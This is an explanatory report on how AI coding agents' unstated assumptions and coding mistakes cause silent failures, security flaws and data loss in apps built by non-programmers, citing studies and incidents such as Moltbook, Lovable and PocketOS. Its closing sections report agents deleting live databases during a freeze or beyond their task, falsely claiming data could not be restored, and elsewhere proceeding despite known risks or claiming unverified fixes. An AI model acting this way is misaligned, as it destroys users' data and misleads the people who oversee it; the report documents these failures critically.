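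The same problem limits what researchers can learn from records of real use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and counted a misalignment between developer and agent only where the developer corrected the agent or objected, so assumptions that nobody noticed are not in its data. It found that 91 percent of the visibly resolved cases took explicit pushback from the developer (cited in He, Liang and Liang, *AppLooper*, 2026). That figure partly follows from how the study identified its cases, so it is weak evidence about how often agents correct themselves.

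### Would a hired programmer be any different?

Like a non-programmer using an AI coding agent, a client who hires a programmer sees the software's screens but cannot read its code. The client may not understand the programmer's emails either, and has overlooked the same questions. Programmers have always filled gaps in what clients told them, often without mentioning it. But a programmer may also notice a problem on the client's behalf, and how much this helps depends on the programmer.

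A programmer who has built booking systems before would probably ask about holidays and late cancellations, and could keep asking as the work went on, though some programmers ask very little. Some of the people Shome and colleagues observed expected an agent to ask questions too. One complained that it had not asked whether they wanted one bed or two. Another thought the slides covered 70 to 80 percent of what they expected and was still waiting for the agent to ask for more information. Programmers' advantage over agents in this respect may be shrinking, since agents in the SWE-Clar benchmark gained a lot from questioning the client first.

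Professional duty is harder to replace. A programmer usually has a contract and a reputation to protect, and may be liable for careless work, depending on the contract and the country. A programmer who expects to be held responsible for a leak of clinical notes has a reason to raise the risk even if the client does not. These incentives are far from perfect, because most programmers need no licence to practise, unlike physiotherapists in many countries, and a cheap freelancer may be impossible to reach a year later. But an agent has no contract or reputation of its own to protect, and a physiotherapist who publishes an app is the one their clients will hold responsible.

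A programmer hired today may also use a coding agent. If they supervise it as closely as the experienced developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* did, the client is partly paying for someone who can notice the agent's assumptions. The paper also repeats a warning that hype may turn non-programmers into "vulnerable developers", who manage real software without the expertise it requires.

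A programmer who stays with a project may also remember why it works as it does. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) points out that AI-generated code does not automatically respect hidden design decisions or the long-standing reasons behind a system's structure. Suppose the physiotherapist says in March that clients must never see draft notes, and nobody writes this down. If an agent in a new session in June builds a feature that lets clients download their records, it may include the drafts. A programmer might remember the conversation, but might also have forgotten it or left the project. An agent with good written notes may do better than the programmer, but a non-technical user has to know which decisions are worth recording, including those the agent made without mentioning them.

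An agent's speed both helps and hurts the user. A programmer might take several weeks and show the owner a few drafts, which gives the owner time to remember the colleague who covers in August. An agent can make the same decisions in minutes. An owner who leaves an agent running comes back to a long, repetitive record and has to work out what has changed, as He and colleagues note. But once the physiotherapist notices that the app has no holidays, the agent can add them in minutes too, without another invoice. Fast repairs limit the harm from many wrong guesses, but they don't help when nobody notices the guess or when it has already erased a client's records.

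Many small clinics could never afford to have a programmer build a custom app, so the more realistic alternative is often an existing booking service. It may fit the clinic less well, but its makers have probably already heard from other clinics about holidays, shared email addresses and last-minute cancellations.

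## How do wrong assumptions break an app that seems to work?

If the booking app doesn't account for holidays, the physiotherapist will find out the first time a client books on one. Other faults, called silent failures, can last for months because the software runs, looks normal and reports no error.

Some silent failures come from wrong assumptions, where the program does what the agent intended but not what the user wanted. Others come from coding mistakes, which keep the program from doing even what the agent intended. An agent's "intention" here means only what its plan, its messages and the labels on the app's screens show it was trying to build. Suppose a client cancels an hour before an appointment and the clinic loses the fee. The agent may have assumed that clients can cancel at any time, or it may have written a 24-hour limit and never connected it to the "Cancel" button. The physiotherapist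 can't tell which happened from the empty slot.

An agent's tests are based on its own reading of the request. They may well catch the unconnected limit, but they would not reveal that the clinic needed a limit the agent never planned, so the physiotherapist has to find that fault.

### A discount that never reaches the total

*FlowCheck*, which mainly presents a tool for checking vibe-coded apps, illustrates silent failure with a small online shop. The owner asks an agent to add promotional codes, and the agent adds a box for the code and an "Apply" button. A shopper with $50 of goods enters SAVE20, a valid code. The program reads the saved total, multiplies it by 0.8 to get $40, and shows the message "Discount applied!" But it never displays or saves the new total, so the shopper still owes $50.

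An owner who tries the button once will probably be satisfied, because the message seems to confirm that it works. The old total is still on the page, but to notice the mistake they would have to look at it, work out what it should be, and know that it should change immediately rather than at checkout. The fault would be harder to catch if the agent had written code to display the new total but not to save it. The screen would correctly show $40 until the shopper reloaded the page, so one click would not reveal that the shop hadn't saved the number.

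Calculating a lower price and then discarding it is a coding mistake, since nobody would do that on purpose. A booking app could fail in the same way by showing "Booking confirmed" without saving the booking.

### Twenty-three failures in four small apps

The shop is an illustration, but the same paper also reports failures its researchers observed. They had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each build four apps: a scheduler for workshop speakers, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. Every system received the same scripted prompts, which asked it in four stages to create the app, add a feature, reorganise the app and change a feature. The researchers compared the result of each stage with their written expectations and found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and every system.

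They grouped the failures into five categories but did not separate assumptions from mistakes, so the last column below is an inference from the behaviour they describe.

| Category | One case | Assumption or mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| The screen does not match the data behind it | In all three galleries, clicking a thumbnail opened a different picture | Mistake |
| A later change drops an earlier rule | All three task boards let a task jump from "not started" to "finished", which an earlier rule forbade | Unclear |
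| The screen offers something that does not work | On two task boards, an area labelled "Move a card here to set aside" ignored cards dropped on it | Mistake |
| A later change breaks a working feature | After the task boards became whiteboards, the cards no longer showed their status | Unclear |
| The app does not save or restore data properly | All three galleries saved favourites by position, so after a reload the saved favourites could be different pictures | Assumption |

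The archive area is easy to classify because its label shows what the agent was trying to build. The favourites are harder to classify. The program saved each picture's position as designed, but the design worked only if the pictures always came back in the same order, which the agent wrongly assumed they would.

Some failures could come from either a wrong assumption or a coding mistake. In DeepSeek's task board, linking task A to task B and then A to C produced a chain from A to C to B. This looks like a bug, but it would be correct if each task could have only one successor, and DeepSeek may have built the board that way on purpose. Lovable's scheduler lost its speakers and schedule on every reload. Lovable may have treated the app as a throwaway demonstration, although the prompt contained the phrase "my speaker list", or it may have left out the saving by mistake.

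Models also have trouble with this distinction, even when they can read the code. The same researchers later planted faults in a shopping app and asked models to find them. With the most detailed prompt, models often found a fault and then dismissed it. One noticed that some products had no quantity limit but called this "likely intentional".

Larger collections of evidence make the distinction even less clear. In the literature review by Siddeeq and colleagues, the most common type of failure was "hallucinated or incorrect generation", found in 109 of the 151 sources that discussed failures. That label covers code that does the wrong thing for any reason.

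The 23 failures can't be turned into a failure rate, because the paper does not report how many expectations the researchers checked. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so the study shows what can go wrong but not how often a non-technical user would miss it. In eleven of the failures, a user's action had the wrong effect, or no effect, on something it should have changed. A user could see these failures, but often only by reloading the page or looking at another screen.

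### How later requests remove earlier rules

At first, each speaker in the speaker scheduler could occupy only one slot. A later prompt allowed several speakers to share a slot, as on a panel. The two rules are compatible, since three people can share the 10:00 slot without any of them appearing in another one. After the change, however, the apps from all three systems let the same speaker take several slots.

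The physiotherapist could run into the same problem. Suppose they ask early on that each client hold only one upcoming appointment, so that nobody fills up the calendar. Months later, they ask for group classes, in which several clients share a slot. The agent might wrongly assume that the new request cancels the old limit, or it might leave the limit out by mistake when it rewrites the booking code. Either way, one client can now book every class in the week. FlowCheck does not establish which of the two happened to the speakers.

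The physiotherapist would naturally test the new feature by putting two clients in one class, and this would work. To find the lost rule, they would have to try something that the app should refuse. They also have no list of the rules still in force. Some are in old messages, later requests have changed others, and some exist only in the code.

Agents are not good at reconstructing such a list. *Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested six combinations of model and coding tool on the records of 44 long projects, which included software, documents and circuit boards. The agent read the earlier conversation, about 190 messages on average, and a new request, then had to write out the relevant requirements as they stood after the request. None of the six combinations produced a completely correct answer in any of the 312 cases where the request contained enough information to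 go ahead.

The standard was strict, because one wrong detail meant failure, and the agents could not look at the project itself. But one omission closely resembles the lost speaker rule. A client asked to move a battery connector to the back of a circuit board. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly recorded the existing requirement for eight mounting holes, then left it out of the updated requirements, although the client had not withdrawn it.

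The study provides little evidence that giving an agent the correct requirements lets it change a project and keep the old rules intact. In a smaller set of 37 tasks, the share of results that passed checks on earlier requirements rose from 51 to 91 percent when agents had the correct list. But the projects already passed those checks at the start, so an agent that changed nothing would have passed too. Across the six combinations, only 9 percent of results passed the test of the newly requested change. Claude Sonnet 5 passed all the checks on earlier requirements but failed every test of the new change.

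*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how often new work breaks old work. The researchers had 12 current models extend existing programs in two to eight stages and kept testing the earlier requirements. Of the requirements that had worked and were tested again, 11.4 percent later failed. At that rate, an app with ten working rules would lose about one of them. When agents were told that a stage had failed its tests, they got all the requirements so far working within two corrections in only 15.4 percent of cases.

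In 75.3 percent of failed runs, the agents had skipped a relevant check of what the user would do, or had tested an internal part or a stand-in instead. New code can pass such a test while the running program still uses the old code. This may be one reason an agent can report that it has verified a repair when the user sees no change.

Duplicate code can also leave an old rule in place. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) found that agents working over several rounds write new versions of functions they have already written, leaving copies in different files. Suppose the clients' booking page and the clinic's own calendar each have a copy of the cancellation rule. If the physiotherapist asks for 48 hours' notice instead of 24, the agent may change one copy and miss the other. The app would then enforce different notice periods depending on where somebody cancelled.

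Faults also carry over from one version to the next. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on projects whose requirements changed over 5 to 15 rounds. Most agents scored 22 to 40 percentage points higher on single rounds that started from a correct version than on whole sequences of rounds, where they built on their own earlier work. Part of this gap arises because a sequence ends at its first failed round, so an agent that passes each round 84 percent of the time has only about a 50 percent chance of passing four in a row. But the stronger agents, which got through more rounds, also lost track of requirements and broke features that had worked.

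The physiotherapist would not necessarily do better by describing the whole app at once. In tests by Feng and colleagues, models completed 40.3 percent of the tasks when they received every requirement at the start and 51.6 percent when they received them in stages. The figure rose to 64.1 percent when a simulated user also reported failures. But the simulated user based its reports on automatic tests of every stated requirement, and the physiotherapist has no such tests.

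### Nine patterns, from misplaced buttons to hidden errors

*9 Critical Failure Patterns of Coding Agents* (2026) reports a broader study by DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University. The lab's researchers built more than 15 apps with Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. They give one example of each pattern. The last column is again an inference.

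| Pattern | Example | Assumption or mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The user asks for a calendar grid and gets a single column of days | Mistake |
| Keeping track of the app's current state | The user drags a task to a new place, and the list ends up in the wrong order | Mistake |
| Business rules | The app applies a discount for large orders to expensive items | Unclear |
| Data | The agent confuses two identification numbers for the same record | Mistake |
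| Outside services | The agent uses a made-up access key instead of asking for a real one | Assumption |
| Security | An assistant shows ordinary users information meant for administrators | Unclear |
| Repeated code | Two parts of the app contain the same connection code | Neither, until somebody changes only one of them |
| Awareness of the whole project | The agent writes its own version of a function that a standard package provides | Neither, if the new version works |
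| Error handling | A request fails, and the screen shows "Generating…" indefinitely | Unclear |

DAPLab does not publish how often each pattern occurred. It ran its tests in November 2025, so newer agents may do better on some of the patterns. FlowCheck comes partly from the same lab, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other. In a separate overview, DAPLab says business rules and error handling are the most common and serious problems because they often go wrong without any visible sign.

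In the business-rule example, a shop gives 10 percent off orders over $40, but the agent takes 10 percent off each item that costs more than $40. A customer who buys one item for $50 pays $45 under both rules, so an owner who tests the discount with that item sees the right price. If the customer adds a second item for $30, the total should be $72, but the app charges $75. Three items at $30 each should cost $81, but the app charges the full $90. If the request was "10 percent off over $40", which could mean either rule, the agent made an assumption. If it was "10 percent off the whole order", the agent made an error, because that request is clear. DAPLab does not give the prompt, so its example could be either.

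Error handling is the code that runs when something fails. If the connection drops while a client is booking, a well-made app shows the client that the booking did not go through. DAPLab found that agents often write just enough error handling to stop the app from crashing. In a journal app, the user presses a button for an AI-written summary, and the request fails. The program records the error in the browser's developer console, a panel for programmers that most people never open, and leaves the "Generating…" message on the screen.

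At least that message eventually looks suspicious. In another version of the journal example, the agent had made up an access key, so the request for a summary could not succeed. The app instead displayed a stock sentence that began "Today was a good day…", which a user could easily mistake for the summary. A crash would have been more useful because the user could have reported it. A hidden error can come from an assumption or a mistake, but hiding it is usually the agent's choice, and few users would think to ask about that choice.

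DAPLab contrasts the visible bugs of traditional software with the silent bugs of vibe coding. This overstates the difference, since programmers have always had to deal with silent bugs too. The more important difference is that a programmer can open the console and read the error.

### Wrong results in real use

Documented cases of non-programmers whose apps gave wrong answers in real use are scarce. The closest is a first-person account on HackerNoon by someone who spent 30 days vibe coding a financial planning tool for company founders. The builder had learned to code about 25 years earlier, returned to it briefly in 2018, and claims to be no more than a beginner. The tool's calculations were off by 20 percent. The builder blames AI's difficulty with precise calculation, but a wrong assumption could also cause an error that large, for example if the tool left employer taxes out of the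 cost of hiring someone.

Such failures may be more common than the scarcity of reports suggests, because people can only write about wrong results they have noticed. An app that stops altogether is easier to notice. In *Artifical Debt*, the developer brendt_gd (2026) describes a phone call from a cousin who had vibe coded an app for a basketball club. About a year after the cousin built it, the app stopped working two days before an important game, and further prompts did not fix it. If the app had been adding up scores wrongly, the cousin might have had no reason to call.

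Experience with programming does not always help. In Nautilus' *AI Made Me Look Foolish. Then I Learned* (2026), a cosmologist who has written code since age five describes spending weeks with AI agents on a program that finds empty regions between galaxies. The new version was ten times faster than the old one, but it mishandled the edges of the surveyed area. The cosmologist had no doubts about it until ten minutes into a presentation, when a collaborator who knew the subject questioned the method without needing to read the code.

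Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, simulated non-technical users in construction. An AI model wrote 150 requests for safety tools in the style of a safety manager, a foreman or a worker, and three other models each wrote a short program for every request. Of the 384 programs that ran, 45.3 percent applied US workplace-safety rules incorrectly. That rate is a poor guide to current agents because the models were small and older, had one attempt at each program, and were told to fill in missing values instead of asking. An AI model also did most of the grading. Two software developers who graded a sample largely agreed with it, but neither was a safety specialist.

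Uddin checked three of the programs against the regulations, and these are more informative than the rate. In one, the foreman asked whether some scaffold planks would break under two people. The program compared the workers' combined weight of 360 pounds with the planks' capacity of 500 pounds and reported that the planks were safe. The regulation requires planks that can hold four times the intended load, which here is 1,440 pounds. The model was allowed to make up the weights, but not to ignore the safety margin. The error may have come from a literal reading of "break", which would be a wrong assumption about what the foreman needed, or from applying the regulation incorrectly.

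The safety manager's request for a trench calculator left less room for interpretation, because it cited the exact regulation. The program used depth limits that are not in that regulation and approved a 10-foot trench without the protection against collapse that it needed. This was a factual error about a rule the user had specified, and it does not seem to be a coding mistake.

In the last case, a worker asked whether a guardrail was strong enough to lean on. The program made up a rail that could withstand 500 newtons and a worker who weighed 70 kilograms, and it correctly reported that the rail was too weak. But it had compared the rail with that worker's weight, about 687 newtons, instead of the 890 newtons that the regulation requires whatever the worker weighs. It would have approved the same rail for a 50-kilogram worker.

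## What happens when the assumption concerns private or live data?

Mistakes with private or live data are harder to undo than a wrong number in a trench calculator, which a safety manager can correct before running the program again. Live data means the real records that a running service depends on, as opposed to test copies. The physiotherapist cannot get a client's notes back once a stranger has copied them, and can restore appointments that an agent deleted only if a backup exists.

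### An app that works for its owner and answers anyone

In many vibe-coded apps, the page in the visitor's browser sends requests straight to a hosted database. *Hacking Moltbook*, an investigation by the cloud security company Wiz, explains how this works in Supabase, a database service popular with vibe coders. The page includes a key that identifies the project, and every visitor's browser receives it, so the key is not secret. This is safe as long as the database has working access rules. Without them, anyone with the key has full access to the database.

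Suppose the booking app stores the physiotherapist's notes this way. The agent could have set any of four rules:

| Who may read the notes | What the physiotherapist sees | What a signed-in client could get | What a stranger could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the physiotherapist | All the notes | Nothing | Nothing |
| Anyone who has signed in | All the notes | All the notes | Nothing |
| Anyone at all | All the notes | All the notes | All the notes |
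| Nobody | An empty page | Nothing | Nothing |

The physiotherapist sees the same screen under the first three rules. The app works for its owner because the owner is supposed to see everything, and the app doesn't need a button that shows the notes to anyone else. The physiotherapist would notice a problem only under the fourth rule.

Access rules that are too loose therefore remain after the overly strict ones have been fixed. Fixing a strict rule can even make it too loose, which is more dangerous. If the physiotherapist reports that the notes page is empty, an agent might get it to load by letting everyone read the notes. The physiotherapist would see the notes again and consider the problem solved. If a stranger then read them, the page would look the same, because reading a record doesn't change it.

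### Flaws in 200 published apps

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked for security flaws in real apps. They searched GitHub, a site where people store and share code, for traces left by two AI coding tools. Claude Code creates a settings folder, for example, and Lovable puts its name in the page's code. They found 74,800 projects and removed tutorials, poorly documented projects and those that were very small or very large. They kept a project only if AI had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90 percent of both the commits and the lines of code. Of the 9,041 that remained, 8,695 were web apps. The researchers randomly chose 200 of the 984 web apps that had a working public address.

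This definition of vibe coding includes experienced programmers who reviewed every line, as long as the agent made nearly all the commits. The study also has no information on the builders' training, and people who put their code on GitHub are probably more technical than most users of app builders. However, Deng and colleagues found flaws about equally often in the Claude Code and Lovable projects, which is some reason to think the result extends beyond programmers' tools.

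To find flaws, two coding agents each examined every app twice, with different security instructions, and produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped flaws that AI had not introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent checked whether an outsider could reach each flaw and tried a harmless test on the live site, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers then reviewed each remaining flaw separately and confirmed the 1,186 that both judged an attacker could exploit.

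To check what this process had missed, two outside security researchers examined 20 of the apps without seeing the results. They found nothing new, although a sample of 20 is too small to rule out a miss rate of nearly 15 percent.

Of the 200 apps, 182 (91 percent) had at least one confirmed flaw, and half of those 182 had six or more. The researchers rated about two-thirds of the flaws high or critical. Access-rule failures were the most common type, affecting 64 percent of the apps. They were also unusually serious, as the researchers rated 268 of the 339 high or critical. About three-quarters of the access-rule failures were in the backend, which the owner never sees. The next most common types were injection, in which the app treats a visitor's input as commands, and faults in how the app verifies a user's identity. Each affected just over half of the apps.

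The 91 percent includes apps with only minor flaws, and some of the apps may have held nothing worth stealing. But one belonged to a healthcare provider and exposed a large volume of customer information, so the physiotherapist's worry is plausible. Small apps are not necessarily safer. The 15 smallest had nearly four times as many flaws per thousand lines of code as the largest, though they had fewer in total, about two each compared with 12.

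Deng and colleagues did not audit any human-written apps for comparison. They print their figures next to those from OWASP, an organisation that publishes a standard list of web security risks. OWASP's rate for access-rule failures is 3.74 percent of apps, against 64 percent in the study. Deng and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, because the datasets differ in what they cover and how the testers looked for flaws. Four AI audits followed by live tests would probably find more flaws than routine scanning in human-written apps too. The study is good evidence that flaws are common in published apps of this kind, but it cannot establish that a human programmer would have left fewer.

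### Where the flaws came from

Two of the researchers read the code, history and comments behind each flaw and labelled how it had arisen. They settled on eight causes.

| Cause | Share of flaws | One case |
|---|---|---|
| The code breaks a security rule that nobody mentioned | 55.5% | A page displays text from outside without the step that stops it from running as code |
| The agent designs the app as a demonstration | 14.7% | The app keeps access tokens in the browser under a disguise that anyone can undo |
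| A protection does not reach the whole app | 9.3% | A new check covers new functions but not 11 older ones |
| A repair weakens security | 8.4% | To get around a login error, the agent adds a second login with a fixed password |
| The app relies on a step the user does not take | 6.1% | The app exports its database as a backup, and the user uploads the file to a public site |
| The agent postpones a task and never returns to it | 4.2% | A login accepts people without checking their password, and a comment says to add the check later |
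| The agent relies on something that does not exist | 1.1% | The code calls an imaginary encryption function, and the app carries on without encryption |
| The instructions are themselves unsafe | 0.8% | A file tells the agent to hide a secret key with a simple letter-shifting code |

The largest category consists mostly of silent assumptions. The demonstration designs also rest on an assumption, this one about what the app is for. An agent that treats a booking app as a demo for a meeting may reasonably skip protections that a clinic needs.

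In the backup case, the app's design assumed that the user would keep the backup files out of the public copy of the project, and it was safe only if they did. An experienced developer would probably do this out of habit, but the user evidently did not know it was their job.

Unsafe instructions from users are rare in the table, partly because the researchers could identify them only when they were saved in the project's files, and most of what users type to an agent is not. The labels are also based on a reading of the finished code, so some flaws that look like forgotten rules may have come from a request that was not saved.

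Deng and colleagues then tested whether the same flaws would come back. For 70 of the flaws, they returned the project to its state before the flaw and asked an agent for the same feature again. They repeated this three times in each of eight set-ups and recorded how often the original flaw or a similar one reappeared.

| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short, non-expert request to GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model | 25.7% |
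| Same request, weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Same request, stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Request adds that the code should be well structured | 22.9% |
| Request adds that the agent should review its changes | 23.8% |
| Agent has extra security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request adds that the app should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

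This result is the most useful one for the physiotherapist, because a person with no training can ask for an app that is "ready for production". The request may work because it corrects the assumption that the app is only a demonstration. It more than halved the rate but did not bring it to zero, and the experiment looked only for the original flaw, so an agent could have avoided that flaw and introduced another.

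The detailed technical request did worst. Deng and colleagues concluded from the agents' logs that the agents followed such a request more literally and used less of their own judgment about security. People who copy an impressive-looking prompt from the internet without understanding it may run the same risk. The result also suggests that more technical users don't necessarily get safer apps, though a real expert might have asked for the missing protection.

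In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw came back, the agent acknowledged the risk in its log but went ahead. It often left a warning, a comment in the code or a recommendation instead of making the app safe.

### Moltbook's missing rule

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and comment. It went viral in early 2026, and its founder said publicly that they "didn't write a single line of code" for it. Wiz's researchers browsed the site like ordinary users and found within minutes that its Supabase database had no working access rules. Anyone on the internet could read and change the data, even without logging in (Fortune, 2026).

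Moltbook's database contained 1.5 million access tokens, each of which would let its holder act as one of the site's agents. It also held about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. In some of those conversations, users had shared keys to their OpenAI accounts, presumably because they believed no one else could read them, so one missing protection on Moltbook also put accounts at another company at risk.

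Moltbook's creator, whom Neowin identifies as Octane AI chief executive Matt Schlicht, is not a clear example of a non-technical user, because he described having a vision for the site's technical architecture. As in the physiotherapist's case, though, the builder left the code to AI, and the site worked. Wiz traces the exposure to a single Supabase setting and attributes such oversights to tools that do not yet work out access controls for the builder. Wiz doesn't report whether the agent ever raised access controls with Schlicht.

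Moltbook's team fixed the problem in a little over three hours, but needed several attempts. The first repair stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive tables, and the second protected the private messages. Wiz then found that anyone could still edit posts. After the team blocked that, Wiz found more open tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses. A founder without Wiz's help might well have stopped after the first repair, because none of the repairs changed how the site looked. Wiz sells security products and benefits from this kind of publicity, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the fault independently.

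Wiz recommends that AI assistants turn on access rules by default when they set up a Supabase database. If the agent then failed to write the rules, the app would show an empty page, which the owner would notice, instead of leaving the database open.

### Lovable and the rule that exists but does not protect

A year earlier, a similar fault had affected many apps made with one product, Lovable. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes finding that one of these, a site called Linkable, would give out the email addresses of about 500 users. Palmer and a colleague then scanned the sites in Lovable's public showcase and found inadequate access rules in 170 of 1,645 projects, about 10 percent. The exposed material included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services.

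The scan covered only home pages, so it could have missed data behind a login. The showcase was not a random sample of Lovable projects, and the figure is from March 2025. Palmer also worked at Replit, a competitor of Lovable, which is a reason for caution. But an engineer at the software company Palantir independently found and publicised the same weakness that April.

Palmer did not establish who built the 170 projects. The initial report to Lovable suggested that many users did not fully understand the database's access rules. This hypothesis is plausible, but the best-documented site, Linkable, does not fit it well, because Palmer later described it as maintained by a Lovable employee.

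According to Palmer, Lovable first denied the problem on X and later deleted its posts. In April 2025, it released a security scan. Palmer objected that the scan checked only whether a rule existed, not whether it was the right one. In the physiotherapist's app, a rule that lets every signed-in client read all the notes would pass such a check. When Palmer tested Linkable again in May, strangers could still read the data. They could also add records, including one that falsely marked a customer as having paid.

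The NVD, the US government's public catalogue of security flaws, lists the fault in *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025). The entry is marked "disputed" because Lovable holds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as 9.3, or critical, in *CVE-2025-48757* (2025). Lovable now sets up basic access rules automatically.

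Even a user who reviews every rule depends on the app builder's own security. TMTPost's *AI 批量造 App，也在批量埋雷*, a Chinese commentary from June 2026, describes a later problem at Lovable itself. A researcher reported that anyone with a free account could reach other users' source code, database passwords and conversations with the AI in projects created before November 2025. Lovable at first blamed part of the problem on users misunderstanding what a "public" project was. It later acknowledged that it had accidentally reopened access to the conversations in public projects while reorganising permissions in February. If this second-hand account is right, Lovable, a software company, made much the same kind of mistake as its customers.

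### Company tools on the open web

Discovering a missing database rule takes some technical knowledge, but other apps were open to anyone who had their address. Red Access, an Israeli security company, was looking into employees' unauthorised use of AI when it found 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* reports that the researchers used ordinary Google and Bing searches for the domains on which these companies host their customers' apps.

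Most of the 380,000 may be public on purpose, as most websites are. In a sponsored article on The Hacker News (2026), Red Access says about 5,000 looked corporate and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. Some gave administrator access to anyone who opened the page. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) says 5,000 held sensitive corporate data, but TechTarget also reports the lower figure. Red Access sells a product for monitoring this kind of activity, so its numbers also serve as advertising.

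The individual cases are better evidence than the totals, because Axios opened several of the apps itself. One contained details of clinical trials across the UK, and another held a cabinet supplier's full conversations with its customers. Red Access also reported an app containing conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children, and a hospital's app containing summaries of doctor-patient conversations.

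Red Access describes the builders as capable employees without security training, such as a marketing manager who makes a campaign tracker. They are more like the physiotherapist than Schlicht is, but the company presents them as typical examples and doesn't give the background of each app's maker. The builders probably assumed that a tool made for colleagues would be visible only to colleagues, but some of the app-building platforms made apps public unless the user changed a setting.

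Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that users choose whether an app is public and can change this with one click, and that public apps are meant to be accessible. Base44 argued that a public app, like a public web page, is not a breach, and said the owners of two of the apps had made them public deliberately. Base44 and Lovable complained that Red Access had withheld the addresses they needed to investigate. Netlify did not respond. Some of the apps went offline after the companies heard about them.

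The companies have a point, since a privacy setting is useful only if some apps can be public. But their answer depends on the user knowing there was a choice. Deng and colleagues call this a mismatch between responsibility and capability, because the agent does most of the design and building while the user, who is least able to review security, is responsible for reviewing it.

### When an agent can delete live data

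An agent also makes assumptions about what it may do while it is building. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was making an app with Replit's agent. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr's own account, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then received empty results from the database and ran commands that destroyed the data. Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent answered that it had "panicked" and run commands without authorisation. This answer is weak evidence about the cause, because a model produces explanations the same way it produces any other text. The answer also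 referred to months of destroyed work, although the project was only nine days old.

The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored because it had destroyed every version. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reported that Replit's rollback feature worked after all. The Stack points out that Replit's guide described rollback as covering database changes. The false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it and given up.

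Lemkin's team had made an assumption too. According to SaaStr's account, the biggest problem was one it had never considered: the version for trying things out used the same database as the version with real records. Someone who sees a button marked "preview" might well assume that nothing done there affects real customers, but at the time, changes made in Replit's preview could affect them.

The warnings in capital letters also had less force than they seemed to. An instruction usually influences what the agent does, but unlike a technical restriction, it does not remove the agent's ability to delete a database. SaaStr concluded that nobody could enforce a true freeze on Replit at the time. If the physiotherapist types "never touch the client records", the records are safe only as long as the agent complies.

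Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. Replit began giving apps separate databases for development and live use, and announced improvements to data recovery and a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. According to NDTV, Masad also offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. SaaStr welcomed the changes, especially the separate databases, but doubted that a planning mode amounted to an enforced freeze.

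Lemkin was working without a developer but was not new to software. In one of the posts, Lemkin quotes a rule learned years earlier from a chief technology officer, never to touch the live database. Knowing the rule did not help, because Lemkin did not know that the agent was already connected to that database.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The best-known comparable case from 2026 happened to PocketOS, a software company whose product handles reservations and payments for car rental firms. In April, its founder, Jer Crane, reported that an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds.

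According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the agent encountered mismatched login details and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It used an access token it had found, which PocketOS had not realised allowed such a deletion. The Verge advises some scepticism about the details because part of the story comes from the agent's own explanation.

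The agent had been working in the test environment, where its mistake should have been harmless. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decision. Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, and issued tokens with very broad permissions. The data was eventually recovered with the help of Railway's chief executive, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

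Both deletions required two mistaken assumptions. The agent acted as though being able to delete data meant it was allowed to, and the people in charge believed the agent could not reach the live data. The second mistake is easier to fix, because a platform can separate test data from live data for every customer at once, whereas nobody can guarantee that an agent will always ask before deleting.

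### Deletions as failures of delegation

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) provide terms for describing such cases. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, from January 2025 to June 2026, and used a language model to find those in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. They found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories. They excluded cases in which the agent was incapable of the task.

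The two deletions involve at least four of the categories. Mittal and colleagues did not classify these cases, so the matches below are inferences from their definitions.

| What the agent did | Category | Share of the failures on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent made changes during a freeze | Instruction violation | 13.0% |
| Cursor's agent went from a problem in a test environment to live storage | Unsanctioned scope expansion | 7.5% |
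| Both agents deleted data without asking | Under-escalation | 4.2% |
| Replit's agent reported that it could not restore the data | Tooling misrepresentation | 3.1% |

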